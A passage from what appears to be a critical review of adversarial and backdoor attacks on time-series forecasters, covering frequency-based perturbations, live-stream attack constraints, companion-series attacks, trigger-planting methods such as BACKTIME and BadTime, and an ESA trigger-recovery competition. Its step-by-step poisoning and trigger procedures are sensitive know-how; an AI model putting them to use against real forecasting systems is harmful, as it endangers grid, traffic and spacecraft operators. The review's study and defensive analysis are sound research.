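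The choice of target makes these results hard to interpret. The target is the true future plus 10% of its absolute value, so the attacker has to know the future, and a forecast that reached the target would do little harm. On one transformer data set, the clean forecast was on average 0.336 from the truth and 0.357 from the target, and the attack reduced the distance to the target to 0.250. If the true values average about 0.8 in size, as standardised values often do, the target is only 0.08 from the truth. In that case, the attacked forecast was at most 0.33 from the truth, so the attack made it slightly, and possibly much, more accurate. The method may well be able to steer forecasts to harmful targets, but this experiment doesn't test whether it can.

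In a smaller test, the attack's only goal was to increase PatchTST's error. *Fre-CW* did best on the second transformer data set, raising the error by 64%, compared with 53% for PGD. On the first, PGD raised it by 31% and *Fre-CW* by 23%, yet the paper claims that its method beat the older ones in this test. Its evidence for stealth is a plot in which the altered series has fewer spikes, and it did not check this with a detector.

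*TSFAdv*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies the idea to black-box attacks. It measures how sensitive a forecaster is to changes in the magnitude and phase of different frequencies, and uses the results to guide its search. The search changes all readings at once in random patterns and compares the outcomes. Because the patterns favour sensitive frequencies, fewer queries are wasted. The attack is limited to 200 queries, barely enough to estimate a single gradient of a 96-step window one reading at a time. If ten frequencies mattered most, the attacker would have only 20 numbers to explore, a magnitude and a phase for each.

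Across seven forecasting architectures, *TSFAdv* reports median improvements of 38.78% in damage measured with dynamic time warping and 26.47% in damage measured by slope misalignment error. These are presumably gains over rival attacks, in which case they don't show how bad the forecasts became. The measure based on dynamic time warping captures distortions of shape but is largely unaffected by delays, which are what a change of phase produces. Slope misalignment error should detect a forecast that rises when the real series falls, so it is probably the better guide for anyone who acts on the direction of a forecast.

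Frequency-based attacks are thus promising but unproven. In the six-model study, smooth low-frequency waves were the weakest of the three patterns for the query attack, which suggests that smoothness alone gives an attacker no advantage. This doesn't contradict *TSFAdv*, which looks for the frequencies that matter rather than assuming they are low.

An attacker also has to keep a wave consistent from one forecast to the next, and can do so by setting its phase by clock time. If the attacker optimises each window separately, as Su and colleagues say existing forecasting attacks do, the phase can jump every hour.

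## Experiments where the attacker works on a live stream

Most attacks on forecasters perturb each window separately, so a reading that appears in several windows gets conflicting values. An attacker on a live stream can deliver only one value for each reading.

### One reading in several windows

Suppose a forecaster reads three hourly temperatures and predicts the next one by adding the two newest and subtracting the oldest. This continues any steady trend exactly: from 20, 21 and 22 it predicts 23. An attacker wants the forecasts to be too high and may change each reading by up to 0.5 °C. The best change lowers the oldest reading and raises the other two, which lifts the forecast by 1.5 °C. Five readings give three overlapping windows, and the attack makes these changes (in °C):

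| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First window | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | | |
| Second window | | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | |
| Third window | | | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

Reading 3 must be half a degree too high for the first two forecasts and half a degree too low for the third. The attacker could supply all three windows only by changing stored readings between forecasts.

A realistic attack on a live stream has to respect three constraints:

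1. Each time stamp has one value, which every window shares.
2. The attacker can't rewrite the past. A reading may change as it arrives, but not after the model has used it.
3. The attacker doesn't know the future, neither the readings that later windows will contain nor the true values that the model is trying to predict.

The second constraint implies the first, because a reading that changes only once has only one value. The reverse does not hold, because an attacker with a complete recording can give each reading a single value and still use later readings to choose it. The second constraint does not weaken an attacker who knows the future readings, since that attacker can plan every change in advance.

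Classifiers that read a sliding window have the same problem. Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, studied a network that helps operators at CERN's Large Hadron Collider rotate a crystal until it steers stray particles into an absorber. The network labels each window of radiation readings according to whether the crystal is aligned. The concern here is noise rather than sabotage, but consecutive windows may still differ only in the newest data point and its perturbation.

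The operators judge by a run of labels, so one wrong label matters little. Fink and colleagues therefore look for "adversarial sequences", in which a consistent set of changes keeps the label wrong from one window to the next. They dismiss sequences of length one as spurious. A simple trial attack found errors that persisted across adjacent windows.

Their classifier also rescales each window to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Altering a single reading changes the window's original mean and standard deviation, which changes the rescaled value of every other reading. An attack computed on the rescaled values can therefore produce a window that no raw signal would give, so the constraint must apply to the raw signal.

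### One change per time stamp

Su and colleagues resolve the conflict by adding up each reading's gradients over all the windows that contain it. In the temperature example, a reading's weights in its three windows are −1, 1 and 1, which add up to 1, so the attack raises every reading by 0.5 °C. Every forecast also rises by 0.5 °C, a third of the increase calculated for the contradictory attack.

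They tested the method on four forecasters with different designs (FreTS, SegRNN, TimesNet and iTransformer) and three data sets, which cover electricity transformer readings (ETT), electricity consumption and road traffic. The attack took ten steps, used momentum, and kept each change within 10% of the original value. For comparison, they adapted eight older attacks, including FGSM, to the one-value rule. The table shows the increase in mean squared error, averaged over the four models. In the transfer columns, the attacker computed the changes on one model and used them on the other three.

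| Data | Clean error | FGSM, adapted | Unified attack | FGSM, transfer | Unified attack, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETT | 0.408 | 6.1% | 10.9% | 4.3% | 6.5% |
| Electricity | 0.204 | 8.0% | 25.7% | 4.4% | 8.0% |
| Road traffic | 0.570 | 3.1% | 9.5% | 0.6% | 2.1% |

On ETT, the unified attack raised the average error from 0.408 to 0.452. The high figure for electricity is due in large part to iTransformer, whose error rose by 55.6%, while the other three models' errors rose by 15% to 24%. Transferring the attack roughly halved the damage on ETT and cut it by more than two thirds on the other two data sets.

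The older attacks were at a disadvantage, however, because Su and colleagues adapted them by picking one of the conflicting values for each reading at random. In the temperature example, a reading would go up two times in three and down one time in three, so the average lift in the forecast would be only 0.17 °C, against 0.5 °C for the unified attack. A fairer adaptation would at least take the majority vote. The unified attack also did nearly as well with one step as with ten, so most of its lead probably comes from adding the gradients, which an adapted FGSM could do too.

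PGD, another baseline, did worse than plain FGSM on all three data sets, probably because ten steps, each a tenth of the limit, can't carry it from an unfavourable random start to the opposite limit. If the gradient always points the same way, the perturbation ends at 75% of the limit on average, which is consistent with PGD doing about three quarters as much damage as iterated FGSM. On road traffic, the one-step and ten-step versions of FGSM have identical scores on all four models. This could happen if no gradient changed sign during the ten steps, but that seems unlikely for four different deep networks.

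The baseline attack by Bayesian optimisation has almost the same score on each target whichever model the attacker computed it on. It evidently learned nothing about the models, so it can serve as a rough test of the effect of noise. Its average effect was +0.9% on ETT, zero on electricity and −1.0% on road traffic, so noise of this kind can't explain the damage from the unified attack.

A separate test on TimesNet with road traffic data shows how much the one-value rule weakens attacks. Without the rule, FGSM raised the error by 85.9%. Under the rule, the unified attack raised it by 15.5% and the adapted FGSM by 3.8%. The 85.9% figure therefore greatly overstates the danger to a live system. Against the other three models, the unconstrained changes raised the error by an average of only 0.2%, compared with 0.9% for the unified attack, so an attacker without access to the model would gain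 nothing by breaking the rule.

When the attacker computed the unified attack on TimesNet and used it on SegRNN, SegRNN's error on road traffic fell by 2.7%. Nearly every attack transferred to SegRNN on this data set lowered its error, so the averages for road traffic combine increases in error with decreases.

The unified attack meets only the first constraint. It computes its gradients from the forecast error against the true future values, and it includes errors from later windows, the last of which starts at the reading being changed. With 96 steps of input and 96 of forecast, the change to a reading depends on values up to 191 steps after it, or almost eight days of hourly data. On a live stream, the attacker would have to know those values in advance or alter old readings. The experiment therefore shows what a consistent attack could achieve with hindsight.

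### Attacking without knowing the future

An attacker who can't see the future can try to predict it. Joe, Shin and Hamm (2022), in *Online Evasion Attacks on Recurrent Models*, did this against recurrent networks, which carry a memory of earlier inputs forward and give an output at every step. The attacker knows the network's internals and wants a chosen output at each step. When a new input arrives, the attack proceeds as follows:

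1. A second model predicts the next few inputs.
2. PGD finds changes to the current and predicted inputs that together bring the outputs closest to the targets.
3. The attacker applies the change to the current input, discards the others, and starts again when the next input arrives.

Joe and colleagues compared the predictive attack with a greedy attack, which considers only the current output, and a clairvoyant attack, which knows the real future inputs. In the classification tasks, the predictive attack achieved 98% of the clairvoyant attack's success rate and 138% of the greedy attack's. An attacker who used randomly chosen past inputs in place of predictions still did 93% as well as the predictive attack. Success evidently depends more on a change lingering in the network's memory than on which inputs come next.

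The perturbation limits behind these averages are very large, with ε as high as 0.6 for inputs between 0 and 1. Two of the four classification tasks use pictures of digits or clothes, which the network reads column by column, and the next column of a picture is easy to predict. The hospital data are a better test. The network there predicts every hour whether a patient will die. With ε = 0.15, the predictive attack produced the chosen label at 85% of the steps, against 52% for the greedy attack, and it still reached 80% when the researchers blended 40% random noise into its predictions. On data from a motion sensor, the same noise cut its success from 34% to 25%, below the greedy attack's 28%.

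Not knowing the model reduced the attacker's success more than not knowing the future did. When the attacker computed the changes on a separately trained model with the same architecture, the success rate in the classification tasks fell to 63% of its white-box value on average. On the hospital data it fell only to 88%, but on the motion data it fell from 54% to 21%.

These attackers choose the outputs they want, so they don't need to know the true values. An attacker who just wants a costly error has a harder task, because pushing a forecast in the wrong direction can make it more accurate. Working at the Spanish research institute IMDEA Networks, Miermont, Fiandrino and Suarez-Tangil (2026) studied this harder task in *On the Effects of Online Black-Box Attacks against Mobile Network Capacity Forecasters*. Their forecaster reads the last six measurements of a mobile cell's traffic and decides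 how much capacity the operator should reserve for the next interval.

The forecaster's loss function treats shortfalls and excess capacity differently because a shortfall breaks the operator's service agreements, while excess only wastes resources. Traffic runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest value in the training data. Reserving less than the demand gives a loss of about 1, however small the shortfall. The loss falls to zero when the reserve exceeds demand by 0.1, then rises by one for each further unit of excess.

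Suppose the forecaster reserves 0.50 and the attacker can move this by 0.12 either way. If demand turns out to be 0.40, raising the reserve to 0.62 costs the operator 0.12, but lowering it to 0.38 causes a shortfall and costs about 1. If demand turns out to be 0.25, the reserve of 0.50 already costs 0.15, and lowering it to 0.38 would cut the operator's cost to 0.03. The attacker has to guess the demand before choosing a direction.

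The attack therefore starts with an estimate of the next interval's traffic. The attacker queries the forecaster with the current reading unchanged, raised by ε and lowered by ε, then picks the version with the highest estimated cost. The attacker changes only the current reading and never revises it later, so the attack respects the ban on rewriting and each time stamp has one value. The attacker repeats this at every step and leaves a reading unchanged only if neither change would raise the estimated cost. After six intervals, the whole input window may consist of altered readings.

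Miermont and colleagues tested the attack on data from 25 cells in Milan, recorded every ten minutes, and on hourly data from 30 cells, released by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). With ε = 0.1 and the better of two levels of estimate, the average cost in Milan rose from 0.13 to 0.31, and the share of intervals with a shortfall rose from 2.9% to 10.5%. On the ITU data, the average cost rose from 0.13 to 0.23, and the share of intervals with a shortfall rose from 2.3% to 4.4%.

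The two sets of forecasts moved by similar amounts, 21% and 17% on average. The forecasts for Milan were more often just above demand, so a small reduction was enough to cause a shortfall. The harm to an operator therefore depends heavily on the safety margin, not only on how sensitive the model is.

The attack consistently beat a random baseline that raised or lowered each reading by ε with equal probability. With perfect knowledge of the next value, the attack could have raised the Milan cost to about 3.1 times its normal level, compared with 2.4 times when it used the better estimates. The damage was greatest in the next forecast, still noticeable in the one after, and faded over the rest of the six-reading window once the attack stopped.

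Miermont and colleagues simulated the attacker's estimates by adding random noise with an average of zero to the true future value, rather than using a forecasting model. Even the better estimates had a mean squared error of 0.025, so they were typically wrong by about 0.16, which is more than ε. But the noise was independent of the forecaster's own mistakes. A real attacker would train on similar traffic and probably miss the same sudden surges as the operator's model, and would then pick the wrong direction when the forecast was most in error. The tests therefore support the method, but they don't establish how much damage it would do in practice.

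The attacker also needs a way to change the traffic itself. Raising it is simple because the attacker's own phones can send more data. To lower it by a tenth of the peak, the attacker must already be sending that much and then stop, which requires loading the cell almost continuously. The attacker must also estimate the current interval's total before it ends.

Another test examined what happens when operators retrain on manipulated data. At ε = 0.2, training on randomly altered readings raised the cost on clean data by 0.25, while training on readings from the attack with the better estimates raised it by only 0.02. Miermont and colleagues suggest that a model can learn the regular pattern of a well-aimed attack without losing accuracy on clean data. If so, an attacker who wants to do lasting harm might do better to alter readings at random.

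An attacker who cannot see future values can also use a universal perturbation, a single fixed pattern prepared in advance. Researchers have tried this on price streams.

### Choosing when to attack

The attackers described so far may alter every reading, but *INTARG* limits how often they may act. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues use three quarters of the initial buffer to train a forecaster and the rest to calibrate prediction intervals, ranges that should contain the next value with a stated probability. At an attack rate of 10%, the attacker attacks whenever the current interval is among the widest tenth of recent ones.

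This rule selects moments when the model's confidence is low, since a wide interval means more uncertainty. The paper mistakenly says that confidence is high at these moments. The rule may still be sensible, because many of the strikes fall at peaks in electricity use, where an error could matter more to a grid operator.

The tests used readings taken every minute in one household and in 25 houses from the Pecan Street collection in Texas. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues describe the rival attack as striking at every step, but they compared the two attacks at roughly the same rate. Their results therefore compare attacking a tenth of the steps, chosen by uncertainty, with attacking a similar number chosen without regard to it. They give no total for attacking every step. The table gives the root-mean-square error at the attacked steps under FGSM in the Pecan Street houses.

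| ε | Selected steps | Steps chosen without the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.230 | 0.098 |
| 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.130 |
| 0.15 | 0.257 | 0.161 |

The selection method seems mostly to find moments when the forecast is already bad. At ε = 0.05, the error at the selected steps is 2.3 times the error at the others, but tripling ε adds only 0.027 at the selected steps, compared with 0.063 at the others. Extending a straight line through each column back to ε = 0 gives errors of about 0.22 and 0.07, so the selected steps would have more than three times the error before any attack. This estimate is rough, since the error may rise steeply at first and then level off. In five of the six combinations of attack method and data set, a larger ε added more error at the unselected steps than at the selected ones. The exception was a momentum attack on the single household.

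Attacking every step with the same ε would almost certainly do more total damage, because it would include the selected steps. Selection lets the attacker intervene less often, and it also seems to make detection harder, though sometimes only slightly. At ε = 0.05, the detector's F1 score against FGSM fell from 0.369 to 0.165 in the single household, but only from 0.279 to 0.226 in the Pecan Street houses.

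It is also unclear whether *INTARG* meets the three constraints. Its gradient attacks need the true next value, and the paper doesn't explain how the attacker gets it. The model receives clean input at steps without an attack, which suggests that an altered reading may return to its original value in the next window. The buffer limits how much history the attacker can store, which is different from preventing the attacker from seeing future values.

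An attacker can try to control when errors occur as well as when inputs change. In one experiment by Joe and colleagues, the attacker could alter every input but aimed for correct outputs during the first three quarters of a sequence and wrong ones in the last quarter. This largely removed the early errors that an ordinary attack caused. In another, on a network that steers a car from camera images, the attacker tried to make the largest error stand out from the average one. The resulting jump was about twice as large as under the ordinary attack, and a driver would have less time to correct it.

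### Damage that survives the constraints

Under the one-value rule, the attack did 18% as much damage as FGSM in the test of TimesNet on road traffic. In the Milan mobile-network study, an attacker with the better estimates caused about two thirds of the extra cost that perfect knowledge would have caused. Multiplying these figures to get 12% would be meaningless because the studies differ in data, model, budget and measure of damage. The mobile-network attack also follows the one-value rule in both of the cases compared. No experiment here adds the constraints one at a time to the same model.

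The later constraints do not always reduce the damage. In the temperature example, an attacker can add 0.5 °C to every new reading without rewriting the past or predicting the future, and the forecasts rise as much as under the unified attack. This works because the attacker always wants to push the forecast in the same direction and the forecaster's weights never change. If the attacker wants the largest error in either direction, or if the model's response depends on readings still to come, the attacker also has to predict the stream.

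## Experiments with injected series and planted triggers

An operator who distrusts a forecast will probably check the recent readings of that series first. An attacker can get around this check by falsifying only companion series, which is called an indirect attack. An attacker with access to the training data can plant a backdoor trigger instead.

### Attacks through companion series

*Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* tests the indirect attack on DeepVAR, a recurrent network that reads ten series together and gives a probability distribution for each future value. The attacker picks a false value t for the target series, either half or double the clean forecast, and looks for the change δ that solves this problem:

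minimise (mean forecast from x + δ, minus t)²

subject to ‖δ‖max ≤ η, s(δ) ≤ κ, and δ = 0 on the target series

Here η is the amplitude bound, and s(δ) is the number of series the attacker alters, which may not exceed κ.

Checking every combination of companion series is impractical when there are many of them, so the paper uses two approximations. The deterministic attack has three steps:

1. PGD looks for the most damaging changes to all ten series at once.
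2. The attacker adds up the absolute changes in each companion series.
3. The attacker keeps the changes to the κ series with the largest totals and undoes the rest, including any change to the target.

PGD optimized the retained changes together with changes to the other series, so rerunning it on the chosen series alone would probably do more damage.

The probabilistic attack instead learns, for each series, a probability of altering it and a normal distribution for drawing the changes. Gradient training can adjust a probability gradually, unlike a yes-or-no choice. However, κ then limits the number of altered series only on average, so a single draw may alter more than κ.

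The experiments used the electricity consumption of individual customers, the occupancy of San Francisco road lanes, taxi rides in New York and views of Wikipedia pages. Forecasts are scored by weighted quantile loss, which measures error across the whole predicted distribution. On data that can't be negative, a model that always predicts zero scores 1. The table shows the loss for electricity when the attacker targeted the last of 24 forecast steps for one customer.

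| Companion series altered (of 9) | Deterministic attack | Probabilistic attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.285 | 0.291 |
| 1 | 0.341 | 0.436 |
| 3 | 0.456 | 0.725 |
| 5 | 0.577 | 0.914 |
| 7 | 0.669 | 0.999 |
| 9 | 0.828 | 1.032 |

Altering five companion series doubled or tripled the loss, so an attacker can do serious harm without altering the target series. The evidence for sparse attacks is weaker. On road traffic, the deterministic attack slightly lowered the loss when it altered one or three series, and doubled the loss only when it altered all the companions.

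The changes are also easy to notice, although the paper calls them imperceptible. As written, the bound η is half the largest past reading across all ten series. If the largest customer peaks at 400 kW, the attacker can add up to 200 kW to the readings of a customer who normally uses 20 kW.

The paper has no random-noise baseline, but one of its tests partly serves the same purpose. The researchers computed an attack on a model that reads only the fifth customer's series, then fed the altered series to DeepVAR. The loss for the first customer rose from 0.288 to 0.322, compared with 0.390 for an attack computed on DeepVAR itself. The attack that made no use of the relationship between the two customers therefore did a third as much damage. In the main experiment, what seems to be the same DeepVAR attack raised the loss to only 0.341, which would make that fraction more than half.

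### Two defences and their cost

The same paper tests two defences. One is randomized smoothing, the averaging over noisy inputs that also yields a certificate. The other is adversarial training against a learned sparse attacker, which alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the forecaster fixed and train the probabilistic attacker to increase its error.
2. Hold the attacker fixed and train the forecaster to give the true future a higher probability despite the altered input.

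This simulated attacker has no information about which series a real attacker will target or how many they will alter. The researchers limited it to five series on average. The table gives the loss without an attack and then when the deterministic attack alters every companion series.

| Data | No defence | Smoothing | Sparse-attacker training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.285 → 0.828 | 0.218 → 0.833 | 0.215 → 0.750 |
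| Road traffic | 0.228 → 0.464 | 0.153 → 0.424 | 0.184 → 0.197 |
| Taxi rides | 1.21 → 2.56 | 1.26 → 2.54 | 1.04 → 2.24 |
| Wikipedia | 0.165 → 0.628 | 0.080 → 0.445 | 0.233 → 0.219 |

The defences improved accuracy on clean data in six of the eight cases. The exceptions were smoothing on taxi rides, which raised the clean loss by 4%, and sparse-attacker training on Wikipedia, which raised it by 42%. The improvements probably occurred because the undefended model had overfitted its training data, and training on disturbed inputs corrected this. With a better-tuned model, the defences might reduce clean accuracy more. The taxi results have little value, because the model did worse than a constant forecast of zero even before the attack.

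Smoothing added little to the benefit of training on noisy data. Under this attack, a model trained the same way but without averaging had a loss within 5% of the smoothed model's on all four data sets.

Sparse-attacker training worked very well on road traffic and Wikipedia data. On electricity data, it reduced the loss under attack by only 9%, and the defended model's mean forecast had a higher average percentage error than the undefended model's whenever the attacker altered three or more series. With all nine altered, the error was 125% for the defended model and 101% for the undefended one.

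### How BACKTIME plants a trigger

*BACKTIME* designs a backdoor attack for forecasters that read 12 steps and predict the next 12. The attacker decides which variables to poison, 30% of them in the main tests, and what false pattern the model should forecast, such as a cone or an upward trend. The rest of the procedure is automatic:

1. A forecaster trained on clean data predicts every part of the training series. The attacker selects the 3% of time stamps where its error is largest.
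2. A small network compares the slow movements of the chosen variables over the whole training period and produces a map of which variables behave alike.
3. A second network, the trigger generator, uses this map and the six readings before each trigger to produce four trigger values for each variable.
4. The attacker overwrites four readings with the trigger and the next seven with the target pattern. Both start from the last genuine reading.
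5. A surrogate forecaster trains on the poisoned data. The generator then adjusts its triggers to bring the surrogate's forecasts closer to the pattern. These two updates alternate.

Trigger readings can differ from the last reading by at most 0.2 standard deviations, and pattern readings by at most 0.4. If a road detector last counted 200 vehicles and the standard deviation is 100, the four trigger readings lie between 180 and 220 and the seven pattern readings between 160 and 240. The generator also has to keep the sum of each trigger's deviations near zero, so that the trigger fluctuates like ordinary noise.

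The researchers chose which time stamps to poison based on a preliminary experiment. They sorted time stamps into ten groups by the clean model's error, then poisoned one group at a time with the same simple trigger. The groups with larger errors were easier to attack, plausibly because the model had learned no strong rule there for the trigger to override.

The main tests used three datasets of Californian road traffic, as well as weather data and electricity transformer readings. The table shows the mean absolute distance between the forecast and the attacker's pattern, averaged over three forecasters, and the forecast error on clean input.

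| Data | Distance, clean model | Distance, random trigger | Distance, *BACKTIME* | Clean error before | Clean error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (PEMS03) | 35.6 | 22.0 | 17.5 | 17.3 | 18.2 |
| Traffic (PEMS04) | 46.8 | 30.0 | 26.2 | 24.3 | 22.6 |
| Traffic (PEMS08) | 40.7 | 34.7 | 21.5 | 19.3 | 19.7 |
| Weather | 94.4 | 23.8 | 15.5 | 12.8 | 8.4 |
| Transformers | 2.58 | 1.59 | 1.41 | 1.25 | 1.14 |

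Accuracy on clean input barely drops, so an operator who monitors only forecast errors would not notice the backdoor. The attack also works on forecasters other than the surrogate, though less well on some of them.

The elaborate trigger generator matters less than the paper suggests. A single random pattern, planted at random times, achieves at least three quarters of *BACKTIME*'s reduction in distance on four of the five data sets, and about a third on PEMS08. The paper also claims that *BACKTIME* beats every rival on PEMS04 whichever forecaster it attacks, but in the paper's own table the random trigger reached a distance of 16.7 for one forecaster, lower than *BACKTIME*'s 25.9.

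The comparison lacks an important control, because the distance for the clean model was measured only on inputs without the trigger. The trigger flattens the last four readings, and the pattern starts at the same level and stays close to it, so a clean model given those four flat values might well forecast something close to the pattern. To measure the effect of the poisoning, the researchers would also have to run the clean model on inputs with the trigger.

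The stealth test ran two anomaly detectors over the poisoned training data. Their AUC, the probability that a detector rates a poisoned stretch as more suspicious than a clean one, was between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance.

### Longer forecasts and delayed effects

A four-step trigger has little influence on a forecast hundreds of steps long. *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by assuming a much stronger attacker, a company to which the victim has outsourced the training. This attacker can alter the data and the training procedure but not the model's architecture, which the victim can inspect.

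*BadTime* splits its trigger into fragments and places them in the variables that most strongly influence the target, as scored by a small attention network. The attacker uses correlations to time the fragments. If temperature affects electricity demand six hours later, the temperature fragment goes six hours before the false pattern should begin. The trigger's initial values are real readings that preceded the closest natural match to that pattern. The attacker then optimises the trigger and the model in turn, giving the backdoor its own weight in the training loss so that the many clean samples don't outweigh it.

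The choice of training samples to poison also differs from *BACKTIME*'s. About a third of the poisoned samples already resemble the target pattern, and the rest differ from it most. If all the poisoned samples resembled the pattern, the model could learn to predict it from their shared features instead of from the trigger.

Xiang and colleagues tested six forecasters on seven data sets, with 96 steps of input and 96 of forecast. The average distance to the pattern was 0.72 for clean models, 0.67 under *BACKTIME* and 0.29 under *BadTime*, while the clean error rose by less than 1%. *BACKTIME* evidently has almost no effect at this length. The comparison is uneven because *BACKTIME* needs access only to the data, while *BadTime* also needs control over the training procedure. On one data set and forecaster, Xiang and colleagues replaced their special loss with the standard one, and the distance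 rose from 0.31 to 0.56, compared with 0.78 for a clean model. About half of the effect in this test therefore depends on control over training.

The false pattern fills only the first 55% of the 720-step forecast, or 396 steps. The target for the remaining steps is the true future, so the claim that the attack reaches 720 steps also needs qualifying.

There is less evidence that the trigger can hide in correlated variables. Xiang and colleagues criticise earlier attacks for placing the trigger in the target variable, where an operator would look first, but note that their own method usually selects the target too. In the main tests, the trigger was in two variables. Using only one, presumably the target, worked nearly as well, with a distance of 0.36 instead of 0.34. Choosing the variables at random worked much worse, with a distance of 0.59, but a random choice of two variables out of seven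 misses the target 71% of the time. The selection network's advantage may therefore come mostly from picking the target.

The victim can try to remove the backdoor before using the model. Pruning the 90% of channels in one layer that were least active on clean data removed only 12% to 34% of the effect. Further training on clean data removed 86% to 95% with half of the original training set, but 18% to 52% with a twentieth of it. A victim who outsourced the training to save computation would have to repeat much of it to remove most of the effect.

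The temporally decoupled backdoor, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, removes a different restriction. Under *BACKTIME*, the false pattern begins immediately after the trigger. According to Xiang and colleagues, the newer attack's trigger also encodes where the pattern should appear, which can be anywhere in the forecast. With five-minute traffic data, a trigger that ends at 8:00 could put a false traffic jam in the forecast for 8:30 and leave the first half hour untouched. This lets the attacker target the time that matters for a decision. The delay can't exceed the forecast horizon, which is at most 12 steps for this attack, or one hour in the example. Xiang and colleagues did not test the decoupled backdoor against their own backdoor.

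### Injection rate and perturbation rate

A backdoor attack has an injection rate in the training data and a perturbation rate in the input window when the attacker uses the trigger. The injection rate affects how well the model learns to associate the trigger with the pattern, but a low injection rate doesn't imply a low perturbation rate.

| Attack | Altered in training | Altered at prediction |
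|---|---|---|
| Indirect attack, one series of ten | nothing | all time steps, 10% of values |
| *BACKTIME* | 3% of time stamps, 30% of variables | 33% of time steps, 10% of values |
| *BadTime*, seven variables | 10% of samples (1% at the lowest) | up to 29% of time steps, 4% of values |

An attacker poisons 1% of the training samples only once, and the trigger can then spoil any number of later forecasts, but perturbing 1% of a live window has to be repeated for each forecast. Comparing the two percentages would make the backdoor seem to take as little effort as a tiny test-time attack, although the backdoor also requires a trigger in the live input.

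Even two injection rates may not be comparable. *BACKTIME* counts the time stamps where an insertion is made, and each insertion overwrites 11 readings. If the insertions didn't overlap, an injection rate of 3% would put false values at 33% of the time steps in the chosen variables. They probably overlap, because large forecast errors tend to cluster, but the true share must still be well above 3%.

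*BadTime* counts training samples, which are overlapping windows cut from the same series. Because it inserts the trigger into each sample separately, the same reading can be altered in one window and unaltered in the next. This breaks Su and colleagues' rule that each time stamp has one value. An attacker can do this by running the training, but not by editing only the stored series.

PEMS03 covers 358 road detectors, so the *BACKTIME* attacker must first alter the training data and later falsify readings from about 107 detectors for the same 20 minutes. The *BadTime* attacker must train the model and then control only two sensors, but for 14 hours each if the data is hourly. The indirect attacker doesn't need to alter the training data, but does need the model's gradients and write access to the companion series' whole input history, including readings the model may already have used.

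An attacker who can write a trigger into the live input could also attempt an ordinary test-time attack. Neither backdoor paper compares its method with such an attack on a clean model under the same limits, so the backdoor's additional damage has not been measured. Its advantage is that the attacker needs no access to the deployed model and little or no computation during the attack.

### Recovering triggers from spacecraft models

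In 2025 the European Space Agency (ESA) held a public competition on defending against such attacks. Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* that operators have to retrain forecasters of spacecraft telemetry regularly as mission phases and conditions in space change, and each retraining gives an attacker another chance to insert false data. They add that the people who check the updated model may not have its training data, for example if a subcontractor supplied the model.

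The organisers trained one clean model on three channels from 14 years of a real mission, with one reading every ten minutes. It reads 400 steps and forecasts 400. They then retrained copies of it on partly poisoned data to produce 45 more models. Each trigger is a block of 75 readings on three channels, or 12.5 hours of telemetry, though some triggers leave one or two channels at zero. The triggers are additive, meaning that the attacker adds these values to the genuine readings instead of replacing them. A poisoned model responds by repeating the trigger in its forecast:

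forecast(X + T) ≈ clean forecast(X) + T

where X is the input and T the trigger. In the organisers' worst case, an attacker uses this to make the model predict the same event over and over, which could send the spacecraft into its protective safe mode repeatedly.

The injection rate again depends on what one counts. In *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*, Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026) report poisoning 1/30 of the original data, a stretch that made up half of the data used for retraining. They added the trigger to this stretch about once every 400 steps, so the roughly 60 copies covered about 0.6% of all time steps in the original series. At prediction time, the trigger covers 75 of 400 steps, or 19%. Some triggers had little or no effect on the model even after retraining, and the organisers discarded them, so the competition doesn't show how often such poisoning succeeds.

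Participants received the clean data, the clean model and the 45 other models, and had to reconstruct all 45 triggers. They knew the triggers' length and that the models repeat them, but not the triggers' shapes. The score is the average error as a share of the trigger's range, with each reading's error capped at 100%.

| Submission | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.173 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.150 |
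| Second place | 0.051 |
| First place | 0.044 |

Half of the 217 teams did better than a submission of zeros, and 34% beat the baseline, many of them by reusing a solution that another participant had published. The winner's error was about three quarters lower than that of a submission of zeros.

The winning method starts with 35 simple shapes, such as steps, lines and waves, and adds each to clean telemetry at several positions. It looks for a shape that strongly changes the forecast and is accurately reproduced in it. Accurate reproduction alone is not enough, because a blank trigger is always reproduced perfectly. Small adjustments and gradient descent then improve the best candidate. The last stage repeatedly subtracts the forecast without the candidate from the forecast with it, and uses the difference as the next candidate. The true trigger is the one shape the model should copy unchanged,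 so a candidate that is already close may move closer with each round.

The competition shows that an auditor can sometimes recover a trigger from the model and clean data alone. It is much weaker evidence that an auditor could tell whether a model is poisoned. Participants knew that the models were poisoned and how long the triggers were, which an auditor usually would not know. Only one of the 45 models had a blank trigger, which is too few to estimate how often the methods would find a trigger in a clean model.

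The winning method also relies on the backdoor's unusual behaviour. A *BACKTIME* model forecasts a pattern that differs from its trigger, so feeding that pattern back into the model would not recover the trigger. *BACKTIME* also generates each trigger from the readings just before it, so the trigger has no fixed shape to recover.

A pattern recovered from a model doesn't prove an attack. Kotowski and colleagues point out that a new sequence of spacecraft commands can leave a similar trace in the model, with a recognisable pattern followed by a predictable response. They asked for the full shape of each trigger, not just a verdict on each model, so that engineers who know the spacecraft could decide whether the pattern is legitimate.

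## Tests on sensor data from plants, machines and patients

The sensors on a machine measure different parts of one physical process, so a false reading from one can contradict true readings from the others. This protects the operator only if the model checks for such contradictions.

### False readings and engine life

Mode and colleagues tested their attack on three neural networks that estimate an engine's remaining life in flight hours. The data came from a NASA simulation of turbofan engines that run until they fail. The attack altered the readings for two temperatures and one pressure, starting at hour 130, when an average engine in the data begins to wear noticeably. They tested a continuous version, which lasted until the engine failed, and an interim version, which lasted 20 hours.

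Every altered reading stayed within its sensor's normal range. The "biased" attack added a constant 0.02%, and the "random" attack added between 0.01% and 0.05%. The table gives the root-mean-square error, in flight hours, for the most and least affected networks.

| Attack | Convolutional network | Gated recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Interim, biased | 31.5 | 17.6 |
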